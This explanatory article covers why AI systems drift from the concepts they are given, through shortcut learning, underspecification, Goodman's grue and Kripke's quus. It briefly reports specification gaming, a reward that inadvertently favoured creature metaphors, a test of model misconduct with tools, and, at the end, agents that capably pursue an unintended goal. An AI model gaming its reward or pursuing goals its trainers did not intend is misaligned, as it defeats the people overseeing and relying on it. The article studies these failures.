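# Why AI systems drift from the intended meaning of the concepts they are given

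## What does it mean for an AI system to drift from a concept it was given?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems apply concepts that people give them. A photo library sorts pictures under "dog", a chatbot produces answers that should be "helpful", and a coding program stops when the job is "finished". Nobody can list every case that such a word covers, so people supply only a sample, such as examples, scores, or a few pages of explanation, and the system applies the concept to everything else. Drift of meaning is a gap between how the system applies a concept and how the people who supplied it meant it. The gap may exist from the start or develop later.

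The intended meaning of a concept is the way of sorting cases, including cases nobody has seen yet, that the people who supplied it would endorse. The concept's extension is the set of cases it covers, and to extend the concept is to apply it to a case outside the training material. A system can match the intended meaning on every case anyone has checked and still depart from it on others. For example, a vision system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car might still miss that cars and aeroplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal (Google DeepMind, 2025), and testing it on car models would not reveal this.

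### How a concept reaches a system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large webs of simple computing units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called "weights", to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over a hundred experts, describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the model over weeks or months. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word. By the end, it can use "dog", "true" and "polite" more or less as the writers of its training text did, although nobody defined those words for it.

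Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images for a model that will be used in radiology. Reinforcement learning uses scores rather than correct answers for the model to copy. The model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

A concept can pass through these stages in four ways. One is through labelled examples, such as thousands of photographs each marked "dog" or "not dog". Another is through a reward that a program computes, such as the score in a game or, in mathematics and coding, a check that the answer is right. A third is through human ratings, which suit concepts that no program can check. Raters compare answers and mark the better ones, without having to define "helpful", and training makes the system more likely to give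 answers like those.

The remaining way to give an AI system a concept is through written instruction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a document called *Claude's constitution* and uses it in training. Askell and Carlsmith describe it there as a detailed account of the company's intentions and the final authority on its vision for Claude. Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals".

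The training specification is everything that reaches the system by these routes, and each route leaves out something different. Labels show which pictures contain a dog, but not which features of the picture make the label correct. A computed reward measures something close to the goal, so a system may raise its score in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call specification gaming. Ratings reflect only what the raters noticed. Even written instructions, which look the most complete, depend on the meanings the model learned for their words elsewhere in training. For example, an instruction to be honest relies on whatever "honest" already covers in that model.

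### Similar cases and different ones

Suppose a network learns "dog" from photographs of pets in daylight. It should easily handle another such photograph, but it may fail on a cartoon or an X-ray of a dog. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the standard terms for this difference: a model interpolates when an input resembles its training data and extrapolates when the input does not. According to the paper, neural networks generally interpolate very well, but when they extrapolate, "failure is almost guaranteed". Inputs that differ in kind from the training data are called "out of distribution". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a small demonstration by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which a network trained on even numbers handled other even numbers nearby but failed on odd ones.

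"Almost guaranteed" seems too strong for large language models. In May 2026 Anthropic reported training Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. The chats contained no tools or actions, but after the training, the rate of misconduct fell to zero in a test where the model itself faced a dilemma and could act on it with software tools.

Whether that was extrapolation depends on how one measures similarity, which experts disagree about. The strict definition is geometric and treats each training case as a point whose coordinates are numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points, like a rubber band around pins on a board. A model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) sets out this definition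 and an awkward claim that Balestriero and colleagues made in 2021, that learning "always amounts to extrapolation".

That could be true when each case has many measurements, because a new case lies inside the hull only if it falls within the range of the training data on every one of them. If it has a 99 per cent chance of doing so on each of 1,000 independent measurements, its chance of doing so on all of them is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

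The pixels of a real photograph are far from independent. Most random grids of pixels look like static, and photographs of dogs occupy only a sliver of all possible grids. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* reports that the AI researcher François Chollet therefore suggests judging interpolation along that sliver (the "latent manifold") in many cases. A new dog photograph can sit between old ones on the manifold and still lie outside their convex hull.

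I take the lesson to be that

 similarity has no neutral measure. Two cases are alike with respect to some features, and a network may rely on different features from the ones people use. To a person, a dog in snow is an ordinary dog. To a classifier that leans on background colour, it may be far from anything in the training set.

Mathematical theory gives limited help in predicting how well a learner will do on new data. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) review three bodies of this theory in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, a joint paper by AI researchers and cognitive scientists. All three apply when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. When the distribution differs, the researchers write, "no guarantees are available in the general case".

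### The child who says "dog"

Children face a similar task when they learn words. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, imagines an adult who points at the family pet and says "dog". The word could be that animal's name, or it could mean pets, poodles, mammals, or anything with spots or four legs. A child who decides it means anything with four legs will apply it too broadly, calling horses and cows "dog", while one who uses it only for the family pet applies it too narrowly.

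A learner can also tie a concept to the wrong feature. In *Overextension in Early Language Development*, Rescorla (1980) followed six children from about twelve months of age, while their mothers kept diaries of each new word and what the child used it for. One boy had played with the buzzer on his parents' alarm clock and listened to his father's watch before he could say "clock". He later used the word for clocks and watches, but also for meters, bracelets, a buzzing radio and a chevron-shaped medallion on the dishwasher. A dial, a buzz, a tick or a place on the wrist was enough for him to call something a clock, whether or not it told the time.

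The six children overextended 149 of their 445 words, about a third, though this count is generous because it includes any word overextended even once. Rescorla concluded that normal extension and overextension are two aspects of one process and rely on many of the same criteria. The same habit led the boy to name both watches and the dishwasher medallion, so his overextension was not a breakdown. An AI system can likewise drift from a concept without malfunctioning.

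Rescorla also saw children pick out a strawberry when asked for one, then call it "apple" minutes later. *A computational theory of child overextension* (Ferreira Pinto and Xu, 2020) lists three explanations researchers have offered for such errors: immature concepts, a small vocabulary, and failure to retrieve the right word. A wrong word is therefore weak evidence that a child has the wrong concept, and the same caution applies to a model's output.

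In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) give examples of AI systems making these errors. One image classifier learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background of their pictures. A self-driving Uber car killed a jaywalking pedestrian, which they attribute to the car having no concept of crossing the street away from a crosswalk. They argue that people cannot hope to align an AI system's values with their own while they and the system use different concepts to understand the world.

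*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, uses a simulation to show how a mismatch in concepts turns into a mistake about values. A simulated person walked through a grid towards a pink goal or a yellow one. Some of the blocks had passable notches, but the person believed every block was solid. The person preferred pink, but could reach it in only one of three grids and settled for yellow in the others. A learning program that assumed the person understood the notches confidently and wrongly inferred that the person preferred yellow. A program that also modelled how the person might see the grid inferred the preference correctly, and the judgements of 100 human participants were much closer to that program's. The grids are simplified, but the same error would be easy to make in a real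 street.

Ilievski and colleagues distinguish three steps. Abstraction forms a general concept from instances, as when a child learns "dog" from a few pets. Extension applies the concept to other situations. Analogy adapts it to fit a new context, much as one child in Rescorla's study called a centipede "comb". Mathematical theories of learning deal mainly with abstraction and are less developed for extension and analogy, where drift appears.

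The same paper distinguishes two kinds of error. A model undergeneralises when a change that should not matter, such as a camera disturbance, disrupts its output. It overgeneralises when it makes a confident false prediction because it ignored a difference that matters. Ilievski and colleagues count hallucination, a language model's plausible but unsupported statements, as overgeneralisation. This classification fits a model that gives a birthplace for an obscure person as fluently as for a famous one, but it does not explain why the model answers at all.

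### Three kinds of drift

When a system misapplies a concept, the remedy depends on how the error came about.

The learned rule may have differed from the intended one all along. Ilievski and colleagues mention a classifier that could tell oranges from avocados by colour alone. On ordinary fruit, its answers would match those of a person who knows what an orange is. An unripe, green orange would expose the difference, even though the classifier has not changed since training. More ripe oranges would not expose it, because the colour rule classifies them correctly.

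A rule that was right, or right enough, can also change later. Developers keep fine-tuning a model and training it with new rewards, and any round can change a concept that nobody meant to change. A long conversation may also shift how a model applies a word, without further training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a mostly harmless instance. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced this partly to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors that mentioned creatures. By early testing of GPT-5.5, goblins were also appearing in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. This is only partly a case of later change, because the reward was a poor measure of "nerdy" from the start and the spread came afterwards.

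In other cases, people themselves have no agreed answer about how a concept applies. Rane and colleagues point out that the word "atom" comes from the Greek for "indivisible". Once physicists had split one, "atom" could mean either the basic unit of matter or the thing that cannot be divided, and earlier use of the word did not settle which. *CoinRun* (2023) defines model splintering as a change in conditions so great that definitions and concepts stop being valid. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) calls extending a concept past such a change "concept extrapolation", or "value extrapolation" when the concept is a preference, a goal or something similar.

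"Drift" is a slightly loose term here, because there is no intended classification for the system to depart from. But the system may still have to act, and its actions can settle how the concept applies before people have decided.

### "Concept drift" in machine learning

Machine-learning papers use the phrase "concept drift" for something else, a change in the data over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) considers a stream of inputs $X$ with labels $y$. At time $t$ they follow a probability distribution $p_t(X, y)$, and the paper calls that distribution the concept. Concept drift has occurred between times $s$ and $t$ if

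$$p_s(X, y) \neq p_t(X, y).$$

The joint distribution $p(X, y) = p(X)\,p(y \mid X)$ can change through either factor. A change in $p(X)$, the mix of inputs, is virtual drift. Bad weather alters what a road camera records, but, as *CaDrift* (2026) notes, what counts as a car stays the same. A change in $p(y \mid X)$ is real drift, where the same input now gets a different label. For example, astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet in 2006. Virtual drift can be detected from the inputs alone, but detecting real drift typically requires newly labelled data. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that authors use "concept drift" and "data drift" interchangeably, and reserves "concept drift" for changes in $p(y \mid X)$.

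Concept drift can lead to drift of meaning. Virtual drift brings in unfamiliar inputs, which expose a rule that never matched the intended concept. Real drift can create a mismatch when people change the concept and the classifier keeps its old rule, as with one that still calls Pluto a planet. But drift of meaning can also happen without any change in the world. The classifier that relied on colour was already wrong about green oranges when its training ended.

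## Why do examples leave a concept's meaning open, and what fills the gap?

A labelled example tells a learner whether the concept applies to one case. To apply the concept to other cases, the learner has to prefer some rules over others, and the examples alone do not supply that preference. When there are few enough possible cases, one can list every rule that fits the examples and see how much they leave open.

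### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a learner can detect only whether an object has four legs, whether it has fur and whether it barks. Three yes/no features allow $2^3 = 8$ kinds of object. For this learner, a concept is a choice of which kinds to include, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible concepts.

A teacher now labels four of the eight kinds to convey "dog".

| Object | Four legs | Fur | Barks | Label |
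|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | yes | yes | yes | dog |
| Cat | yes | yes | no | not a dog |
| Lizard | yes | no | no | not a dog |
| Fish | no | no | no | not a dog |
| Hairless dog | yes | no | yes | none |
| Sea lion | no | yes | yes | none |
| Bat | no | yes | no | none |
| Loudspeaker playing a recorded bark | no | no | yes | none |

A rule can include or exclude each of the four unlabelled kinds, so $2^4 = 16$ rules still fit the examples. One is "anything that barks", which includes the sea lion and the loudspeaker. Another is "four legs and a bark", which correctly includes the hairless dog. "An ordinary dog or a bat" fits too. For each unlabelled kind, eight rules include it and eight exclude it, so a learner that treated all 16 as equally likely would do no better than chance at classifying it.

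A fifth label, that a sea lion is not a dog, would not help much. Eight rules would remain, and four of them include the hairless dog, so the learner would still have only an even chance of classifying it correctly. When a learner gets cases beyond its examples right, it does so because it favoured some rules before it saw the labels. Researchers call this tendency inductive bias. More generally, under the "no free lunch" theorem that Ilievski and colleagues cite, all learners without prior knowledge generalise equally well when their performance is averaged over all possible distributions of data.

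The numbers are much larger for real inputs. In *Magical Categories*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images, a number with 19,729 digits, and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". A learner with no bias would have to see every possible image, labelled, before it learned the concept.

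Children can learn what "dog" means from a handful of pets. Ilievski and colleagues attribute this to strong common-sense expectations about how objects and people behave, which humans get from evolution, experience or both. A child never considers that the word might mean "dog or bat", but it is hard to say what is wrong with that meaning.

### Grue and quus

One might hope to throw out such rules because they look contrived. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found an obstacle to this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry sets out step by step. Someone has examined many emeralds before some future time $t$, and all of them were green. Goodman defines a new word:

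$$x \text{ is grue} \iff \begin{cases} x \text{ is green}, & \text{if someone examines } x \text{ before } t\\ x \text{ is blue}, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every emerald in the notebook is grue as well as green, so the same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue." But if all emeralds are green, the first one anyone examines after $t$ will be green, whereas if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

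Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in "grue" is no reason to prefer "green". Goodman made this point by adding "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as ordinary words would need the date to define "green": a thing is green if it is grue and examined before $t$, or bleen and not examined before $t$. Each vocabulary can be defined from the other in the same way, so no test of a rule's form can favour "green".

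A rule's length depends on the vocabulary it is written in, so a preference for shorter rules doesn't by itself determine which rule a learner picks. A neural network has something like a vocabulary, which comes from its design and the features it learns easily, and those features may not be the ones English has words for.

Goodman's solution was that "green" is preferable to "grue" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, or words that cover the same things, in many more past predictions. This describes how people choose but doesn't prove that they choose correctly. It also suggests a difference between AI systems, since a language model learns from an enormous record of human word use, while a network that starts from random weights and is trained only on photographs has no such record to draw on.

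Saul Kripke's "quus", from his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, seems to be the same argument applied to numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives a version in which quus, or "quaddition", matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise yields 5. A woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant quus, which fits all her earlier sums as well as addition does, so to be consistent she should have answered 5.

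Kripke grants that it is "absolutely wild" to suggest the teacher meant quus rather than plus, but he wants to know which fact about her refutes it. His doubt is about what makes it true that she meant one rule and not the other. The grue problem is different because everyone knows what the two hypotheses are, and the question is which one the evidence supports.

She could appeal to a general instruction she learned at school, but the sceptic can reinterpret its words too. She could appeal to her disposition to give the sum when asked, but some numbers are too large for her to take in, and the sceptic can define quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Kripke also objects that a disposition concerns what she *would* answer, whereas meaning is supposed to settle what she *ought* to answer.

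The objection matters here because intended meaning, understood as what people would endorse, is itself a kind of disposition. This causes no problem in most cases. Nearly everyone who saw a hairless dog, for example, would call it a dog. But where people have no settled reaction, there may be nothing for a system to match, a possibility that philosophers of language discuss as "open texture". Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and philosophers still disagree about how to avoid it. Developers don't need to settle that dispute to see that labels record the labeller's answers but not the rule the labeller used to reach them.

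### Features that always occur together

Even a large number of examples cannot settle which of two features a concept refers to if the two always appear together. Goodman met this problem earlier, when he criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reconstruct qualities such as colours from bare experiences. Carnap's method grouped experiences that resembled one another in some part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if green only ever appears alongside black, the method finds black and misses green. Goodman called this the "constant companionship difficulty".

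Cows and grass appear together in many photo collections. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows in pasture but fail on a cow at the beach, and one that captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Suppose that every cow in the training set stands on grass and no other animal does. Then "cow" and "grass" fit the labels equally well. A single labelled photograph of a cow on sand would separate them, but a million more photographs like those in the training set would not.

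In a toy experiment from the same paper, researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: sort by shape, sort by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the stars and moons around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to sort by position.

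Geirhos and colleagues call such rules shortcuts. They work on data that resemble the training set but fail on data that differ. Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of their data that they held back from training. This test cannot reveal shortcuts, because the held-back images contain the same coincidences. Yudkowsky tells a story about an army network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks. It got every held-back photograph right but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. Yudkowsky says the story "might or might not be fact", and he never found its source.

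In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues thought the evidence already suggested that larger datasets would not make shortcuts disappear. It was reasonable to hope they would, because larger datasets include more unusual cases. But a dataset a hundred times larger, collected in the same way, would still show most of its cows on grass.

### Fifty copies of one classifier

If several rules fit the examples equally well, training the same network twice might produce two different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on data held back from training, and they begin with a case where the algebra is easy to follow.

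A standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns: the rate $\beta$ at which infected people pass on the disease, and the average number of days $D$ for which they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so fitting the early curve, however carefully, can determine only that difference. If the difference is 0.2 a day, then $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ fits perfectly, and so does $\beta = 0.25$ with $D = 20$. By the standard formula for the peak, about 1.5 per cent of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values, and about 48 per cent with the second.

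The team then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices in training such as the starting weights. On ImageNet photographs held back from training, the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9 per cent correct with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

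Models with similar overall scores can also differ in their individual answers. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. All 50 copies scored close to 26 per cent on it, yet any two of them gave different answers on about half the pictures. On ImageNet photographs of the same classes, they disagreed on about a quarter. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because models that are usually wrong can be wrong in many ways, but the copies had not all learned the same flawed rule.

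Language models varied in a more worrying respect, which was how strongly they associated occupations with gender. The researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, by pretraining it five times and fine-tuning each result twenty times. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. All the versions did it about equally well, but they differed in how much closer they rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". Across the versions, the correlation between these gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The task did not require these associations, and they did not show up in the ordinary test scores.

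D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the failure of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious moles. The ink predicted cancer in the training photographs, perhaps better than anything visible in the skin, so the most accurate model on those data would use it. Retraining with another seed would produce the same fault. With underspecification, a good rule is among those that fit the data, and the seed helps determine whether training finds it.

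These models date from 2020 or earlier and are small by current standards. The same study's evidence on larger models supports the optimists' view, so it is discussed below.

### Why the background wins

The random seed affects some of what a model learns, but shortcuts are far too regular to be explained by the seed. A simple calculation with two features shows where the regularity comes from.

Let the label be $y = +1$ for a dog and $y = -1$ for anything else. Each picture has a background signal of strength 3 and a shape signal of strength 1, and in training both always agree with the label, so every picture is the pair $(3y, y)$. A linear model gives each signal a weight and adds them up. To reproduce the labels exactly, the weights must satisfy

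$$3w_{\text{background}} + w_{\text{shape}} = 1.$$

Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the labels. The weights $(0, 1)$ use only shape, which is what the teacher wanted, and $(\tfrac{1}{3}, 0)$ use only background. Ordinary training that starts from zero ends at $(0.3, 0.1)$, which uses both. Each correction changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its signal, so the background weight grows three times as fast as the shape weight until the pair fits the labels.

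These weights also have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit. Their sum is 0.1, compared with 0.11 for background alone and 1 for shape alone. D'Amour and colleagues use the general version of this fact in their analysis of a simple network.

Now show the model a dog-shaped object on a background that had always gone with "not a dog". The output is

$$0.3 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.8,$$

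and the model answers "not a dog". Nothing in the training data favoured the background as a guide to dogs. It was merely louder.

The starting point also matters. From $(-0.1, 0.9)$, the same training ends at $(0.02, 0.94)$, which also fits every example but follows the shape when the two conflict. This is a small example of underspecification, since both starting points lead to equal training scores but opposite answers in those conflicts.

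*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's "availability", how easy it is for a network to pick up, from its "predictivity", how well it predicts the label. The researchers built datasets in which they could adjust each separately, and found that deep networks could rely on a more available feature even when a less available one was more predictive. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the two also interact, with a shortcut becoming more available as its correlation with the true label rose.

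### Simple rules first

A feature can be easy to learn because it is prominent or because the rule that uses it is simple. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested an extreme case of the second kind, using artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The network used only the simple one. Scrambling all 249 complex features left its performance perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

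That result depends on the simple feature never being wrong. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) also tested simple features that worked only for some groups of cases, and in those tests the complex features kept some of their influence. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers took a network that had been following a shortcut and retrained only its final layer, using data from the situation they cared about. This was enough to recover the intended features, which were already in the network but had little effect on its output.

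Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a learner gives up a simple rule for a complex one. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels for $N$ pictures in as few bits as possible. One can send a rule $p$, plus corrections wherever the rule predicts badly. Leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, the expected cost is

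$$L(p) + N \times D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per picture that its poor predictions cost. A good learner, on this account, picks whichever rule makes the total smallest.

Suppose a background rule takes 100 bits to state and adds 0.5 bits per picture, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and adds 0.1. The background rule has the smaller total until 2,500 pictures, after which the shape rule does and the learner switches to it. So more data can move a learner off a shortcut, provided that the complex feature predicts better. If both features predict perfectly, as in the linear example, $D(p)$ is zero for both and the simple rule keeps the smaller total however much data is added.

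The theory also implies that too much data can lead a network away from the intended rule. A rule that worked out where each photograph came from and adjusted for the habits of that place would take 5,100 bits, plus only 0.05 bits per picture. Beyond 80,000 pictures, its total would be lower than the shape rule's, yet it might fail on photographs from somewhere new. Marty and colleagues therefore expect a window between too little data, which produces crude shortcuts, and too much, which can produce elaborate ones. They tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and found that networks moved between rules as the theory predicts. These digits are very different from ordinary photographs, and nobody knows where the window lies for a large model, or whether it has one.

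Simplicity, measured by the length $L(p)$, depends on the learner here too, as Goodman would have expected. The network that sorted stars and moons by position was fully connected, so it had direct access to each pixel's location. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken that shortcut. The easy rule is sometimes the broad one, which matters when developers fine-tune a model on a narrow task.

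### An elephant-skinned cat

The best-known claim about which rules image classifiers tend to learn comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and had people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify them. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, while those of ResNet-50, one of the networks, did so only 22.1 per cent of the time.

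The researchers then repainted the ImageNet training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81 per cent of the time. The network's design had therefore always allowed it to use shape, but it could label the original training photographs without doing so.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the diagnosis. They point out that the texture in the hybrid images covered the background as well as the animal, and included colours and bits of outline. The human participants had answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy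 without texture. When they cut the images into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape such as the outline of an ear, the network kept only 28 per cent of its accuracy, while people kept 76 per cent.

Both results could be right, because the experiments measure different things. In the linear model above, removing the background signal leaves an output of 0.1 for a dog, which is still positive and therefore correct. Removing the shape signal leaves 0.9. By a removal test, the model depends on neither feature, but its output follows the background whenever the two conflict. Similarly, a classifier that stays accurate without texture may still follow texture when it conflicts with shape. However, the criticisms of the hybrid images do make the 22 per cent figure less reliable, and "CNNs see texture" oversimplifies what these networks do.

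### Do learners converge on the same concepts?

A more hopeful view is that the choice of rule depends in large part on the world, not just on the quirks of each learner. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. Wentworth expects a wide range of learners, human or artificial, to form concepts that summarise the same few details that do, because those are worth knowing.

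A passage in *unnatural categories are optimized for deception*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar idea to trees. Trees form a cluster, and the concept "tree" contains what they have in common. Given the concept, each tree varies independently of the others. If concepts of this kind are discrete, with gaps between them, two learners trying to work out what a word refers to should choose the same concept. They would not choose "dog or bat", since dogs and bats share little that other animals lack. One complication in the passage is that people could breed new trees that all lie towards one side of the cluster, and would then have to argue about whether these count as trees.

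Some evidence supports convergence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that as networks become larger and more capable, they increasingly agree about which things are similar, even when one learned from images and the other from text. The 2020 underspecification study by D'Amour and colleagues also provides some support. Copies of a much larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, disagreed on 25 per cent of ObjectNet pictures, against 51 per cent for the ResNet-50s. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the larger classifier's copies were also twice as accurate, and models that are right more often agree more often.

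More recently, Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62 per cent of its accuracy without local shape, more than double the older figure and much closer to the human one. Of the models they tested, those trained on pictures paired with text matched people most closely, which is roughly what one would expect if human language conveys human categories.

The same study also has evidence for the other side. Some fairly recent designs still depended heavily on local shape. Reliance also varied by field: models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images relied most on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied on texture more than the others did. That may be sensible, since a field of wheat has little shape, but it suggests that learners converge on whatever predicts well in their own data. Marty and colleagues'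 result is an even bigger problem for the optimists. If a rule that exploits the quirks of each source predicts best, then better learners with more data will converge on that rule, and will agree with one another but not with the people who labelled the pictures.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) argues against trusting convergence for the concepts that matter most. It criticises Bill Hibbard's proposal to train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would surely be able to tell a smiley face from a person.

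Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could tell a human smile from a microscopic smiley face, since any program can detect that two images differ. But the training set, which contains smiles, frowns, cats and boats, fits a concept of "smile" that includes the microscopic faces as well as one that excludes them. People find the exclusion obvious because they know what the concept is for. For another purpose, such as sorting paintings, they would count the Mona Lisa's painted smile. Yudkowsky calls categories like Hibbard's "unnatural" because their boundaries depend on human values in all their detail, so an intelligent system with other purposes would have no reason to draw them in the same place.

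He adds a case in which people themselves had to work out the boundary between living and dead. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support led to a long public dispute. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so no number of labelled pictures of living and dead Greeks would show any of the considerations that bear on her case.

So the disagreement is partly about which concepts are natural. Wentworth's argument is strongest for "tree" and Yudkowsky's for "good", and one can accept both. Language models add a consideration that is missing from both the grue example and Hibbard's smiles. Human values are a pattern in human writing, so a model that predicts human writing well has to learn much of that pattern, including which smiles people care about. This is a serious reply to the claim that no machine would draw the boundary where people do. It is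 a weaker reply to the worry about training, because a model can contain a concept without using it, like the networks that held the intended features but still followed the background. If Hibbard's labels fit both "smiles" and "happy people", a model that has both concepts must still settle on one, and the labels don't determine which.

### Can a written definition close the gap?

A definition can settle cases that examples leave open. In the counting example, defining a dog as a domesticated animal descended from wolves includes the hairless dog and excludes the sea lion, the bat and the loudspeaker. This leaves only one of the 16 rules that the four labels allowed. A definition can also separate features that always appear together in the examples. Telling a cow classifier to judge by the animal and ignore the background helps more than adding another million pictures of cows on grass,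 if the classifier can follow the instruction.

Kripke's sceptic would challenge that condition. Suppose the woman who says "plus" explains that to add two numbers, one counts out both heaps and then counts them together. This refutes the quus hypothesis only if "count" keeps its ordinary meaning for numbers above 57. She can define "count" in further words, but the sceptic's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is that the general rule is just as open to a deviant reading as the word it was meant to explain. Yudkowsky, who approaches the problem from engineering, similarly thinks that neither labelled examples nor written definitions will be enough to convey "good".

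In practice, people stop defining words when they reach ones that everyone present already uses in the same way, and a language model has learned many such words. How much a definition helps therefore depends on whether its words are clearer, in the doubtful case, than the word it defines. "Descended from wolves" is clearer than "dog" when the question is whether a sea lion is a dog. But "helpful means serving the user's real interests" is hardly clearer than "helpful" when a user asks for something unwise, because it is just as hard to tell what the user's real interests are. Definitions also tend to be hardest to write where people need them most. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to write down formally, which is why people use machine learning.

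A written statement has another use, which is less vulnerable to the sceptic's argument. D'Amour and colleagues recommend treating it as a contract, an explicit claim about how the model will behave that somebody can then try to disprove. For example, a few photographs of cows on beaches can test the claim "Recognises cows against any background", however the model interprets those words. A similar test would have quickly exposed the position rule for stars and moons. It would not expose a rule that fails only in cases nobody thought to test, and Kripke's sceptic would place the divergence in those cases.

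## How can an agent keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal?

A classifier that has learned the wrong rule produces a wrong label, which does no further harm unless somebody acts on it. An agent takes a series of actions, in a game or on a computer, and can skilfully follow a wrong rule through many of them. An agent that does badly somewhere new may have lost its skills, or it may have kept them and be pursuing a goal its trainers never intended. Researchers call the second case goal misgeneralisation.

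Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) published the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They say an agent's goal has misgeneralised if, after its surroundings change, it earns little reward under the function $R$ it was trained on because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, $R'$. If the agent gets stuck or moves at random, they call it a failure of capability generalisation.

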